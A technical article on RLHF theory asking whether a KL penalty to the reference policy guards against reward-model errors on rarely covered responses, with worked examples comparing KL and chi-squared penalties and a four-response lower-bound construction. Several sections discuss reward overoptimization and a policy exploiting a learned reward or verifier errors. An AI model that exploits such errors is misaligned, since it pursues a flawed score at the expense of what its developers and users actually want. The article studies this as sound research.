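# Whether a KL penalty to the reference policy provides pessimism when coverage is weak

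## The learning problem: preference data, a learned reward and a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who judge them. It starts from a model that already writes passable answers, normally because developers have trained it on good examples. Judges compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to score well. Because the scores are estimated from limited data, some will be badly wrong. To avoid training the language model towards those errors, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Whether this penalty protects against errors on answers that the comparisons barely cover is a mathematical question, and stating it precisely requires a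 few definitions.

Theorists treat the language model as a policy π, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. They treat the whole response as a single choice, although the model produces it token by token. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the simplest account of the data, a prompt comes from some fixed distribution, π_ref generates two responses to it independently, and a judge picks the better one. Judges are not consistent. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, their hired labelers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time on a subset of tasks, and the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. So the standard model of the judge is a probabilistic one. The Bradley–Terry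 model supposes that every response has a true reward r⋆(x,y), which nobody observes, and that

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r⋆(x,y₁)) / [exp(r⋆(x,y₁)) + exp(r⋆(x,y₂))] = σ(r⋆(x,y₁) − r⋆(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal rewards split the judge's choices evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out.

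The developers then look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Writing y₊ for the response that won a comparison and y₋ for the one that lost, the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is the function in some class (in practice, a neural network with adjustable weights) that maximizes

Σ log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)),

the sum running over all n comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Most of the theory makes the simplifying assumption that π_ref alone generated the data, because then the responses the judges saw come from the same distribution that the penalty keeps the policy close to.

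### The penalty and the policy it produces

Maximizing r̂ alone would push the policy onto whichever response has the highest score, right or wrong. So RLHF maximizes the score minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old:

average over y from π of [ r̂(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence because it averages over responses from the new policy, rather than over responses from π_ref as the forward version does. In the usual implementation, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training code adds up the log-probability differences token by token and applies the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

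This objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two policies coincide, so π_r is the unique maximizer. People call it the softmax policy. It takes the probabilities of π_ref and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially in the reward.

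A prompt with two possible responses shows what β does. Suppose π_ref gives the common response, a, probability 0.99 and the rare response, b, probability 0.01, and suppose b's score under r̂ is 1 higher than a's. With β = 1, the softmax policy raises b's probability from 1% to 2.7%. With β ≈ 0.22 the two responses become equally likely, and with β = 0.1, b's probability is 99.6%. The formula uses only r̂, π_ref and β, so these numbers are the same whether b really is better or r̂ is wrong.

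The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π_r/π_ref stays between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) for every response, though at β = 0.1 the upper limit is about 22,000. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this bound. The softmax policy also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under π_ref.

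In practice, β controls the KL divergence less reliably than the formula implies. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Theoretical analyses mostly ignore this variation and assume that training finds the softmax policy exactly.

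Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the softmax policy by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, since it sums over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. The likelihood of the judges' choices then becomes a function of the policy alone, and DPO picks the policy that maximizes

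Σ log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] ).

DPO does not train a separate reward model or sample from the policy during training. It uses β log(π/π_ref) as the reward instead. If the candidate policies are exactly the softmax policies of some class of rewards, DPO has the same solution as the two-stage procedure with exact optimization.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the data cover only part of the response space, a policy trained by DPO can end up at infinite reverse KL divergence from π_ref, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a reverse-KL penalty. Two-stage RLHF samples from the current policy as it trains, so it measures the penalty directly and can limit it. The results about softmax policies apply to both methods, but infinite divergence is an additional risk for DPO.

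### Where the learned reward is reliable

The comparisons contain information about a response only if it appears in them. In the two-response example, 50 comparisons mean 100 draws from π_ref, and the chance that b never appears is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When that happens, the likelihood does not depend on r̂(b), so the value of r̂(b) comes from the network's starting weights or from extrapolation.

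Maximum likelihood's guarantee on reward error is an average over π_ref. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) bound the mean squared error in the reward gap between two responses drawn from π_ref, and their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. They regard this as intrinsic to Bradley–Terry, because once one response wins nearly every time, further comparisons give little information about how much better it is. The average error can be small while the error on a rare response is large. Suppose r̂ is exactly right on a and too high by 1 on b. The estimated gap between two draws from π_ref is wrong only when exactly one of them is b, which happens about 2% of the time, so the mean squared error is about 0.02. But for a policy that always answers b, the estimated average reward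 is too high by 1.

This is the mechanism behind overoptimization, the loss of true reward that comes from optimizing a learned reward where it is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues described the risk as a distributional shift, in which the reward model is trained on samples from the old policy and then applied to samples from a very different one. They tried to reduce it by collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's samples during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's samples. On their simpler style-matching tasks, the fresh data made little difference. Fresh comparisons cost money and are often impractical to collect. The problem here is offline, meaning the dataset is fixed before the policy starts to change.

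To say how far a policy strays from the data, Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient

C^π = average over y from π of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

with prompts averaged as well. It equals 1 for π_ref itself and grows as π puts more weight on responses that π_ref rarely generates. Up to a scale and a shift it is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is why a penalty on that divergence will turn up later as a rival to the KL penalty. Other work uses the worst-case density ratio, the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C^π is never the larger of the two.

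The policy that β ≈ 0.22 produced above answers a or b with probability one half each. Its density ratios are 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for a and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for b. The worst-case density ratio is therefore 50, while the coverage coefficient is 0.5 × 0.505 + 0.5 × 50 ≈ 25.3. The two measures agree for a policy that always gives the same response. Both are 1.01 if it always answers a and 100 if it always answers b.

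### Regret, guarantees and pessimism

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π. The regret of a learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π⋆ is J(π⋆) − J(π̂). The comparison policy can be any policy one would like to match, even if it isn't optimal. J excludes the penalty because the penalty is a training device and the developers care about the true reward. Some papers instead compare policies on reward minus penalty, which gives the regularized regret, and different theorems apply to it.

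With 50 comparisons and no sight of b, no method can be sure of matching a policy that always answers b, should b happen to be the better response. Matching a policy that always answers a is another matter, because the data are full of a. A single-policy guarantee makes this expectation formal. It bounds the regret against each π⋆ by something that depends on how well the data cover π⋆ and on nothing else about coverage, typically of the form

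J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √( C^(π⋆) · log|Π| / n ),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Since π_ref has a coverage coefficient of 1, a method with such a guarantee cannot do much worse than the model it started from. Huang and colleagues call this the gold standard for offline learning, and it is hard to see what more one could ask of a fixed dataset.

An all-policy guarantee replaces C^(π⋆) with the largest coverage coefficient among all candidate policies. It holds even for a greedy method that maximizes r̂ with no penalty. In the two-response problem, if the comparison policy always answers a, this raises the coefficient from 1.01 to 100, so getting the same bound on regret takes about 99 times as many comparisons. With a real language model, most possible responses have tiny probabilities under π_ref, and the largest coefficient can be so large that the bound is vacuous.

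Methods that achieve single-policy guarantees are usually pessimistic, meaning that they choose a policy by a lower bound on its value that accounts for uncertainty in the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard recipe of replacing the estimated reward with one that is, with high probability, below the true reward. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, do this in a simplified setting where the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. For each response, they take the average observed reward and subtract a margin proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the response appears in the data. A response with a high average from two observations can then rank below one with a slightly lower average from two hundred. Their algorithm also keeps a KL penalty,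 but its pessimism comes from the margin.

### Two traps in the notation, and the question itself

Ji and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both write the penalty strength β as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. The "large regularization" regime in Ji and colleagues therefore has a small η.

Definitions of "coverage" vary even more. Huang and colleagues use the average C^π. Ji and colleagues use nearly the same symbol for the worst-case density ratio, taken at the policy that is optimal for the regularized objective. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines both its single-policy and its all-policy coefficients by the largest ratio. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a different kind of coefficient instead of a density ratio. It compares the error in reward gaps under the policy of interest and a baseline policy with the typical size of that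 error in the data, and takes the worst case over a class of reward models. Two theorems can therefore both assume "single-policy" coverage but require conditions of quite different strength. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) lists results for the reverse-KL penalty without any added pessimism. These results all concern the regularized objective, and they depend on either all-policy coverage or a factor that can grow exponentially in η.

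Below, C^π is the average and "worst-case density ratio" means the maximum. Regret is on the true reward unless otherwise stated. The learner fits r̂ by maximum likelihood to n comparisons of responses from π_ref, then chooses π̂ to maximize the average of r̂ minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Can β be chosen so that the regret of π̂ against any π⋆ has a bound that depends on coverage only through C^(π⋆)?

Practitioners had reason to expect the KL penalty to provide pessimism, because the learned reward is accurate on the kind of response π_ref generates and the penalty discourages other kinds. Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and Rafailov and colleagues all wrote that one purpose of the KL term is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The same reasoning appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the KL penalty is still the standard remedy for a policy that exploits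 errors in its reward model.

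## What a penalty must do to count as pessimism

Ji and colleagues' margin depends on how often a response appears in the data, whereas a KL penalty depends only on π and π_ref. Judging whether a KL penalty can also provide pessimism requires a condition that applies to any penalty.

Write e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r⋆(x,y) for the error in the learned reward, which is positive where r̂ is too high. The average of e over responses from π is the amount by which the learned reward overstates the value of π. Call it the overstatement of π, and write Pen(π) for the penalty. The penalty passes the test if, for every policy π that the learner might choose,

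overstatement of π − Pen(π) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number, the remainder.

A short argument connects this test to regret. The learner picks π̂ to maximize the average of r̂ minus the penalty. If the penalty passes the test, then

J(π̂) ≥ average of r̂ under π̂ − Pen(π̂) − δ
 ≥ average of r̂ under π⋆ − Pen(π⋆) − δ
 = J(π⋆) + overstatement of π⋆ − Pen(π⋆) − δ.

The first line is the test applied to π̂. The second holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π⋆ on the learner's own objective, and the third splits r̂ into r⋆ plus the error. Rearranging gives

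J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Pen(π⋆) + understatement of π⋆ + δ,

where the understatement is the overstatement with its sign reversed. The learned policy has disappeared from the right-hand side. Whatever π̂ turned out to be, its regret depends on the comparison policy and on δ, and a single-policy guarantee needs exactly this. The bound also shows why one cannot simply make the penalty enormous. An enormous penalty passes the test with ease, but it then enters the regret bound through Pen(π⋆). A useful penalty has to be large where r̂ overstates a policy's value and modest on the policies one would like to match.

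The idea comes from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), which studies learners that take a sequence of actions and observe noisy rewards. The paper requires a margin for each situation and action that is at least as large as the estimation error, with high probability for all of them simultaneously. A learner that subtracts this margin from its estimates then has regret of at most twice the margin, averaged over what the comparison policy does. The factor of two arises because the margin bounds errors in both directions, so it also covers underestimates of π⋆'s value.

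The test has to hold for every policy because the learner chooses its policy using the same data that contain the errors. Jin and colleagues call the result a spurious correlation. They illustrate it with a one-step problem in which each estimate is an average of noisy observations. Every estimate is right on average, so a policy fixed in advance would have an average overstatement of zero, but a policy that picks the highest estimate overstates its reward on average. Suppose ten responses all have true reward 0, and the learner has seen each of them once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.54 on average. If some responses are seen less often than others, their estimates are noisier and so more likely to be the highest.

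Jin and colleagues' margin must cover the error on each response separately. The KL penalty would fail this stricter test because β log(π/π_ref) is negative on any response that π makes less likely than π_ref does, so subtracting it adds a bonus. The test above requires the penalty to cover the error only on average over π, which is enough for the regret argument.

### The chi-squared penalty passes

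Let ε² be the average of e² over responses from π_ref. Maximum likelihood controls essentially this quantity, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The problem is to turn an average over π_ref into a statement about some other policy π. For a single prompt, write the overstatement as a sum over responses and split each term in two:

Σ π(y)·e(y) = Σ [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] · [√π_ref(y)·e(y)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of the sum of the squared first factors times the sum of the squared second factors. The squared first factors add up to Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), which is the average of π/π_ref under π, or C^π. The squared second factors add up to ε². So

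overstatement of π ≤ √(C^π · ε²).

With many prompts, the same step works on prompts and responses together. Now subtract a penalty of β·C^π. Writing s for √C^π, what remains is at most εs − βs². This is a downward parabola in s with its peak at s = ε/(2β), where its height is

ε²/(4β).

No policy can leave a larger remainder, even one that always gives the rarest response, because the overstatement grows at most as the square root of C^π, while the penalty grows in proportion to C^π and eventually exceeds it. Since ε² falls like 1/n, β can fall like 1/√n and the remainder will still shrink to zero like 1/√n.

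Comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so Huang and colleagues state their version of the Cauchy–Schwarz step for differences, with one response drawn from π and the other from π_ref. They point out that the KL divergence does not measure how far the accuracy of r̂ under π_ref carries over to another policy. They also show that the penalty is necessary, because Cauchy–Schwarz alone limits the regret to roughly √((C^(π⋆) + C^(π̂))·ε²), which is an all-policy guarantee since π̂ could be any candidate. Subtracting the penalty removes C^(π̂) from this bound.

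### The remainder under a KL penalty

For the KL penalty, one can calculate the worst remainder exactly. The previous section rewrote the average reward minus β·KL as a constant minus another KL divergence. The same algebra works with the error e in place of the reward. Define π_e as the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(e/β). Then for every π,

overstatement of π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log E_ref[exp(e/β)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_e),

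where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. The last term is zero when π = π_e and lowers the total for every other policy. The worst remainder over all policies is therefore exactly

β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

This is the Gibbs variational formula, or Donsker–Varadhan formula. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language-model agents that work together, proves it by the same decomposition. The remainder here depends on the average of an exponential, rather than the average of e² as it does for chi-squared. A large error on a rare response can dominate the exponential average even when ε² is tiny.

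Suppose r̂ is exact everywhere except on responses with total probability p under π_ref, where it is too high by R. The worst KL remainder becomes

β log(1 − p + p·e^(R/β)).

Dropping the 1 − p can only lower this, so the remainder is at least R − β log(1/p). To bring it down to some small δ, the penalty strength must satisfy

β ≥ (R − δ)/log(1/p),

or about R/log(1/p). At β = R/log(1/p) exactly, the term p·e^(R/β) equals 1 and the remainder is still about 0.69β. Above that value it falls quickly.

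This example uses the two-response prompt again, but b now has probability 0.005 under π_ref, and r̂ is right about a and too high by 1 on b. With 50 comparisons, the chance that b never appears in the data is now about 61%. Since ε² = 0.005 and log(1/p) = log 200 ≈ 5.3, the threshold for β is about 0.19. The figures below are calculated directly from the two textbook inequalities and are not a published result.

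| β | Worst remainder with KL | Probability of b under the policy that attains it | Upper limit on the remainder with chi-squared, ε²/(4β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.74 | over 99.9% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 99.1% | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 43% | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 12% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 3.6% | 0.0025 |

At β = 0.1, the worst policy answers b 99.1% of the time, so the learned reward overstates its value by 0.99. Its KL divergence from π_ref is 5.2, so the penalty is 0.52. That leaves an overstatement of 0.47, nearly half of the original error. At β = 0.5, the worst policy hardly favors b, and the remaining overstatement drops to 0.016. Nearly a third of that is unavoidable, because r̂ overstates even the value of π_ref by 0.005.

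The last column slightly overstates chi-squared's advantage over KL. C^π is smallest at π_ref, where it equals 1, so a penalty of β·C^π is at least β for every policy, while the KL penalty is zero for π_ref. Subtracting this constant β does not change which policy the learner picks. With the resulting penalty of β·(C^π − 1), the worst chi-squared remainder at β = 0.1 is 0.017, from a policy that answers b about 3% of the time. The KL remainder is still 27 times as large.

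### Why rarity costs so little in KL

The difference comes from how much each divergence grows when a policy moves probability onto a rare response. If a policy puts probability q on a response that has probability p under π_ref, with q much larger than p, the KL divergence is about q·log(q/p) and the coverage coefficient is about q²/p. For q = 0.5 and p = 0.005, the KL divergence is about 2.0 and C^π is about 50. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.2, which is less than an overstatement of 0.5, and the chi-squared penalty is 5. If the response is a hundred times rarer, the KL penalty rises only to 0.43, still less than the overstatement, and the chi-squared penalty rises to 500.

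Statistical uncertainty follows the second pattern. A response with probability p appears about 2np times in n comparisons, and the typical error of an estimate based on N observations is proportional to 1/√N. An estimate for a response that is a hundred times rarer is therefore ten times noisier, until the error reaches the maximum the reward range allows. For a policy that puts probability q on the response, the overstatement is around q/√(np), or √(q²/p)·√(1/n), where q²/p is the coverage coefficient again. As p shrinks, the logarithm in the KL divergence grows far more slowly than √(q²/p).

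Neither penalty uses the data directly. The chi-squared penalty passes the test because it treats rarity under π_ref as a proxy for scarcity of data. This works only when the comparisons come from π_ref or a policy close to it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a penalty that does use uncertainty about each reward. It starts from a probability distribution over a response's reward r and replaces the reward with −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the expectation is over that distribution. This is the variational formula with the signs changed. If the distribution is normal with standard deviation s, the formula subtracts s²/(2β) from the mean reward, so a rare response whose reward is certain is not penalized. Here β sets the amount of caution about the reward, while the β in the KL penalty sets the distance from π_ref. The paper notes that the two need not be equal.

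### Which errors a KL penalty does cover

The KL penalty protects well against errors on extremely rare responses because, with R and β fixed, the worst remainder shrinks as p shrinks. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, the penalty is adequate once p is well below e^(−10), or about 0.000045. Common responses are not a problem either, because the comparisons determine their rewards. The risk comes from responses that are too rare for the data to determine their rewards but too common for the penalty to suppress. With n comparisons, their probabilities range from roughly e^(−R/β) to roughly 1/(2n).

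The p in these formulas is the total probability of all the responses that share an error. A language model can therefore fall outside the safe side of the range even though any particular long answer has a minuscule probability under π_ref. If the reward model overrates every answer that ends with a certain flattering phrase, and π_ref ends 0.5% of its answers that way, then p is 0.005. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about models trained on answers that an automatic checker scores. It uses the KL divergence to limit how far the probability of answers that exploit the checker can move from its value under the reference policy. This limit guarantees a low probability only if the reference policy rarely gives such answers and the KL divergence is small. In the two-response case, a divergence of 5.3 is enough for the policy to go from answering b 0.5% of the time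 to always answering b.

Raising β to about R/log(2n) would close the dangerous range. For R = 1, that means β ≈ 0.22 with 50 comparisons and β ≈ 0.07 with 500,000. With ten thousand times as much data, β falls by a factor of only three, whereas it would fall by a factor of 100 under the 1/√n schedule available with a chi-squared penalty. The regret bound contains β·KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref), so it shrinks as slowly as β does. Huang and colleagues find a similar logarithmic threshold, β = 1/(2 log n), in a problem with four responses.

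General inequalities limit the overstatement in terms of the KL divergence, but they need more than a small average error. *TeamTR* derives one from the variational formula. If e averages zero under π_ref and never exceeds A in size, the overstatement of π is at most A·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)). This resembles the Cauchy–Schwarz result, with the largest error in place of the typical one. Subtracting β·KL leaves at most A²/(2β). For A = 1 and β = 0.1 this limit is 5, which is useless because the overstatement cannot exceed 1. More data will shrink ε but may not reduce A.

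A stronger penalty brings the average error back into play. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), which concerns decisions that must hold up when the environment changes, combines the variational formula with Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on the exponential average of a bounded quantity. Applied to reward errors that span a range of at most R, the same combination gives a KL remainder of at most

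average error under π_ref + σ²/(2(β − R)),

where σ² is the variance of the error under π_ref and β must be larger than R. This is close to the chi-squared result, since it depends on the typical squared error. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the softmax policy can make no response more than about 1.65 times as likely as it was under π_ref. The learner is safe from errors of size 1 because it can hardly move. If the errors have no upper limit, the exponential average may be infinite for every β, a case that belongs with heavy-tailed rewards.

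*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) treats a KL-regularized policy as one prepared for an opponent who alters the rewards within limits. In the notation used here, the worst alteration lowers the reward of each response by β log(π/π_ref), so it raises the reward of any response that is less likely under π than under π_ref. The opponent has to balance decreases against increases, and a weaker penalty leaves the policy robust to smaller decreases. Even a policy that always answers b is protected against a decrease of only β log(1/p). For p = 0.005 and β = 0.1, that is 0.53, about half the error of 1 in the example. The protection reaches 1 at β ≈ 0.19, the same logarithmic threshold as before.

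### Failing the test and choosing badly

The test covers every policy, although the learner chooses only one. The error left after subtracting the KL penalty is largest for the policy proportional to π_ref exp(e/β), which reweights π_ref using only the reward error e. The learner's policy is instead proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β), where the estimated reward r̂ includes the true reward as well as the error.

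In the two-response case, suppose b is truly worse than a by 1. The error of 1 then makes their learned rewards equal, so the softmax policy is π_ref, which answers b 0.5% of the time, and the learner does not move toward the dangerous policy. Suppose instead that a and b are equally good. Then r̂ scores b higher by 1, and at β = 0.1 the learner chooses the worst policy in the table. The learned reward overstates that policy's value by 0.99, but its regret is zero because b is as good as a.

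The learner loses true reward when b is worse than a by less than the error, because r̂ then ranks b above a. Even then, a larger β might reduce the loss without doing too much harm. A proof that the KL penalty fails therefore needs a problem in which a small β lets the learner follow the error and a large β keeps it from matching a policy that the data cover well.

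## A four-response problem in which no KL strength works well

Huang and colleagues built a problem with one prompt and four responses in which no KL strength works well. The safe response has reward 1/2, and π_ref gives it half the time. Two responses are rare, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. A filler response with reward 0 takes up the remaining probability. The learner knows that the true reward is one of two functions, r₁ or r₂, which differ only in which rare response is excellent and which is worthless.

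| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r₁ is the true reward. The best policy always gives rare 1, but its coverage coefficient is 2n, so n comparisons are too few to guarantee matching it. A more modest goal is to match the policy that always gives the safe response. Its coverage coefficient is 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should come within roughly 1/√n of its reward.

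The filler is included to make a strong penalty perform badly. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an older counterexample, in which a learner picks whichever option has the highest average reward in its data. The paper proves that the learner's error can stay constant even when almost all the data come from the best option, because a poor option with few observations can look excellent by chance. A large KL penalty would solve that problem, since a learner that stays at π_ref already chooses the best option nearly every time. In the four-response problem, π_ref earns only about 0.25, half the reward of the safe response, so staying at π_ref also fails.

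### One hundred comparisons

A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n responses, each of which is rare with probability 1/n. The chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 6.25% for n = 2, 13.4% for n = 100 and never more than 13.6%. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound of 0.06 in their proof. They count one response per comparison instead of two, but their bound still holds because the exact chance never drops below 6.25%.

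When neither rare response appears, r₁ and r₂ assign the same probability to every choice the judge made, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish them and may wrongly return r₂. The table below shows the softmax policy when it returns r₂, with n = 100 and β = 0.1. Each weight is the response's probability under π_ref times exp(r̂/β), and dividing it by the total weight, 184.8, gives the response's new probability.

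| Response | Under π_ref | Learned reward | Weight | New probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 · e⁵ ≈ 74.2 | 40.1% | 0.5 |
| Rare 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | under 0.01% | 1 |
| Rare 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 · e¹⁰ ≈ 110.1 | 59.6% | 0 |
| Filler | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.3% | 0 |

The policy gives a worthless response about 60% of the time. Its true reward is 0.20, so its regret against the safe response is about 0.30. The true reward of π_ref is 0.255, so training has made the model worse. The penalty is larger for this policy than for always giving the safe response, but not by enough to offset its higher learned reward. The policy has a learned reward of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.27, which leaves 0.52. Always giving the safe response has a learned reward of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.07, which leaves 0.43.

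A different β changes the outcome a good deal. These figures use the same wrong reward and n = 100:

| β | Safe | Rare 2 | Filler | Regret against the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 62% | 1% | 37% | 0.19 |

Rare 2 is n times less likely than the safe response under π_ref, but its learned reward is higher by 1/2, which multiplies its relative weight by e^(1/(2β)). The two weights are equal when β = 1/(2 log n), or 0.109 for n = 100, a logarithmic threshold like the one in the previous section. At or below this threshold, the learner gives Rare 2, which is worthless, at least as often as the safe response. The regret is at least 1/8 for every n and about 1/4 or more when n is large, so more data do not help.

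Above the threshold, the filler becomes the main problem because the policy stays too close to π_ref. However, β = 1/log n is a good compromise. The weights of the safe response, rare 2 and the filler are then roughly √n/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so the regret is about 1/√n, which is as low as the single-policy guarantee requires. The one-prompt problem therefore shows that a small β is dangerous, but it does not rule out every β.

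### A second prompt makes the compromise expensive

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to get the full result, Proposition A.1. The two prompts are equally likely, and π_ref has the same probabilities on both. The hard prompt is the one above. On the easy prompt, r₁ and r₂ both give the safe response a small reward ζ and every other response 0, so the learner has no uncertainty about the rewards. But the same β applies to both prompts, and a β large enough for the hard one prevents the policy from exploiting the known rewards on the easy one.

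On the easy prompt, the softmax policy gives the safe response with probability e^(ζ/β)/(e^(ζ/β) + 1). This is close to 1 only if β is well below ζ. Huang and colleagues set

ζ = log 2/(2 log n),

which is about 0.075 for n = 100. At the hard prompt's threshold, β = 1/(2 log n), the ratio ζ/β is exactly log 2, so the policy gives the safe response with probability 2/3. A larger β brings the probability down towards 1/2. The learner thus loses at least ζ/3 on the easy prompt whenever β is at or above the threshold. Averaging over the two prompts halves this to ζ/6.

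If ζ were larger, the learner could follow the reward on the easy prompt despite a strong penalty. If ζ were much smaller, the learner would lose almost nothing by ignoring the reward. Setting ζ proportional to 1/log n makes this loss as large as the threshold allows, up to a constant.

Proposition A.1 combines the two cases. With probability at least 0.06, the regret against always giving the safe response is

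- at least 1/16 if β ≤ 1/(2 log n), because the learner follows the error on the hard prompt;
- at least log 2/(16 log n) if β ≥ 1/(2 log n), because the penalty holds the policy back on the easy prompt.

The second limit is slightly lower than ζ/6 because the proof uses a simpler inequality. The comparison policy still has a coverage coefficient of 2. Huang and colleagues state the proposition for DPO with an added fine-tuning loss of any weight, including zero, which gives ordinary DPO. DPO and two-stage RLHF with exact optimization both return the softmax policy of the fitted reward here, so the result applies to both.

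When the fit returns r₂, the lowest regret that any β achieves is about 0.057 for n = 100, 0.013 for n = 10,000 and 0.0057 for n = 1,000,000. Ten thousand times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten, whereas a 1/√n rate would reduce it by a factor of a hundred. The gap keeps widening as n grows, because halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons. At small n, the constants matter more than the difference between the rates. For example, the regret of 0.057 at n = 100 is less than 1/√100 = 0.1.

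### Slow convergence, with no proof of inconsistency

The published version of the paper reports a rate of 1/log n for DPO "regardless of β", compared with 1/√n for a chi-squared penalty with a suitable β. Huang and colleagues call DPO's rate exponentially slower. No β therefore gives the KL penalty a single-policy guarantee of the usual form, even if the developers know n and the coverage of the comparison policy in advance.

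However, the problem changes with n, because the rare responses become rarer and ζ becomes smaller as the dataset grows. The proposition gives, for each dataset size, a problem on which every β does badly, as lower bounds on worst-case regret usually do. It does not imply that regret on one fixed problem falls as slowly as 1/log n. In a fixed problem with four responses, the rare ones eventually appear many times, the fit identifies the right reward, and β can safely go to zero. A language model has so many possible responses that, with most realistic datasets, π_ref will give some kinds of answer only about once in n samples, though whether the reward model overrates them is an empirical question.

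Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their construction does not prove inconsistency above the threshold, meaning regret that stays away from zero as the data grow. With bounded rewards, the logarithmic schedule for β from the previous section gives an upper bound on regret. If β is a constant divided by log n, and the constant is larger than the largest possible error, the worst remainder goes to zero and leaves β·KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) as the main term. Since the KL divergence is at most log C^(π⋆), the regret is at most of order log C^(π⋆)/log n. This bound comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem, and depends on coverage only through the comparison policy. The KL penalty can therefore provide a kind of pessimism for bounded rewards, but at a rate so slow that it would rarely be useful.

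### Objections to the construction

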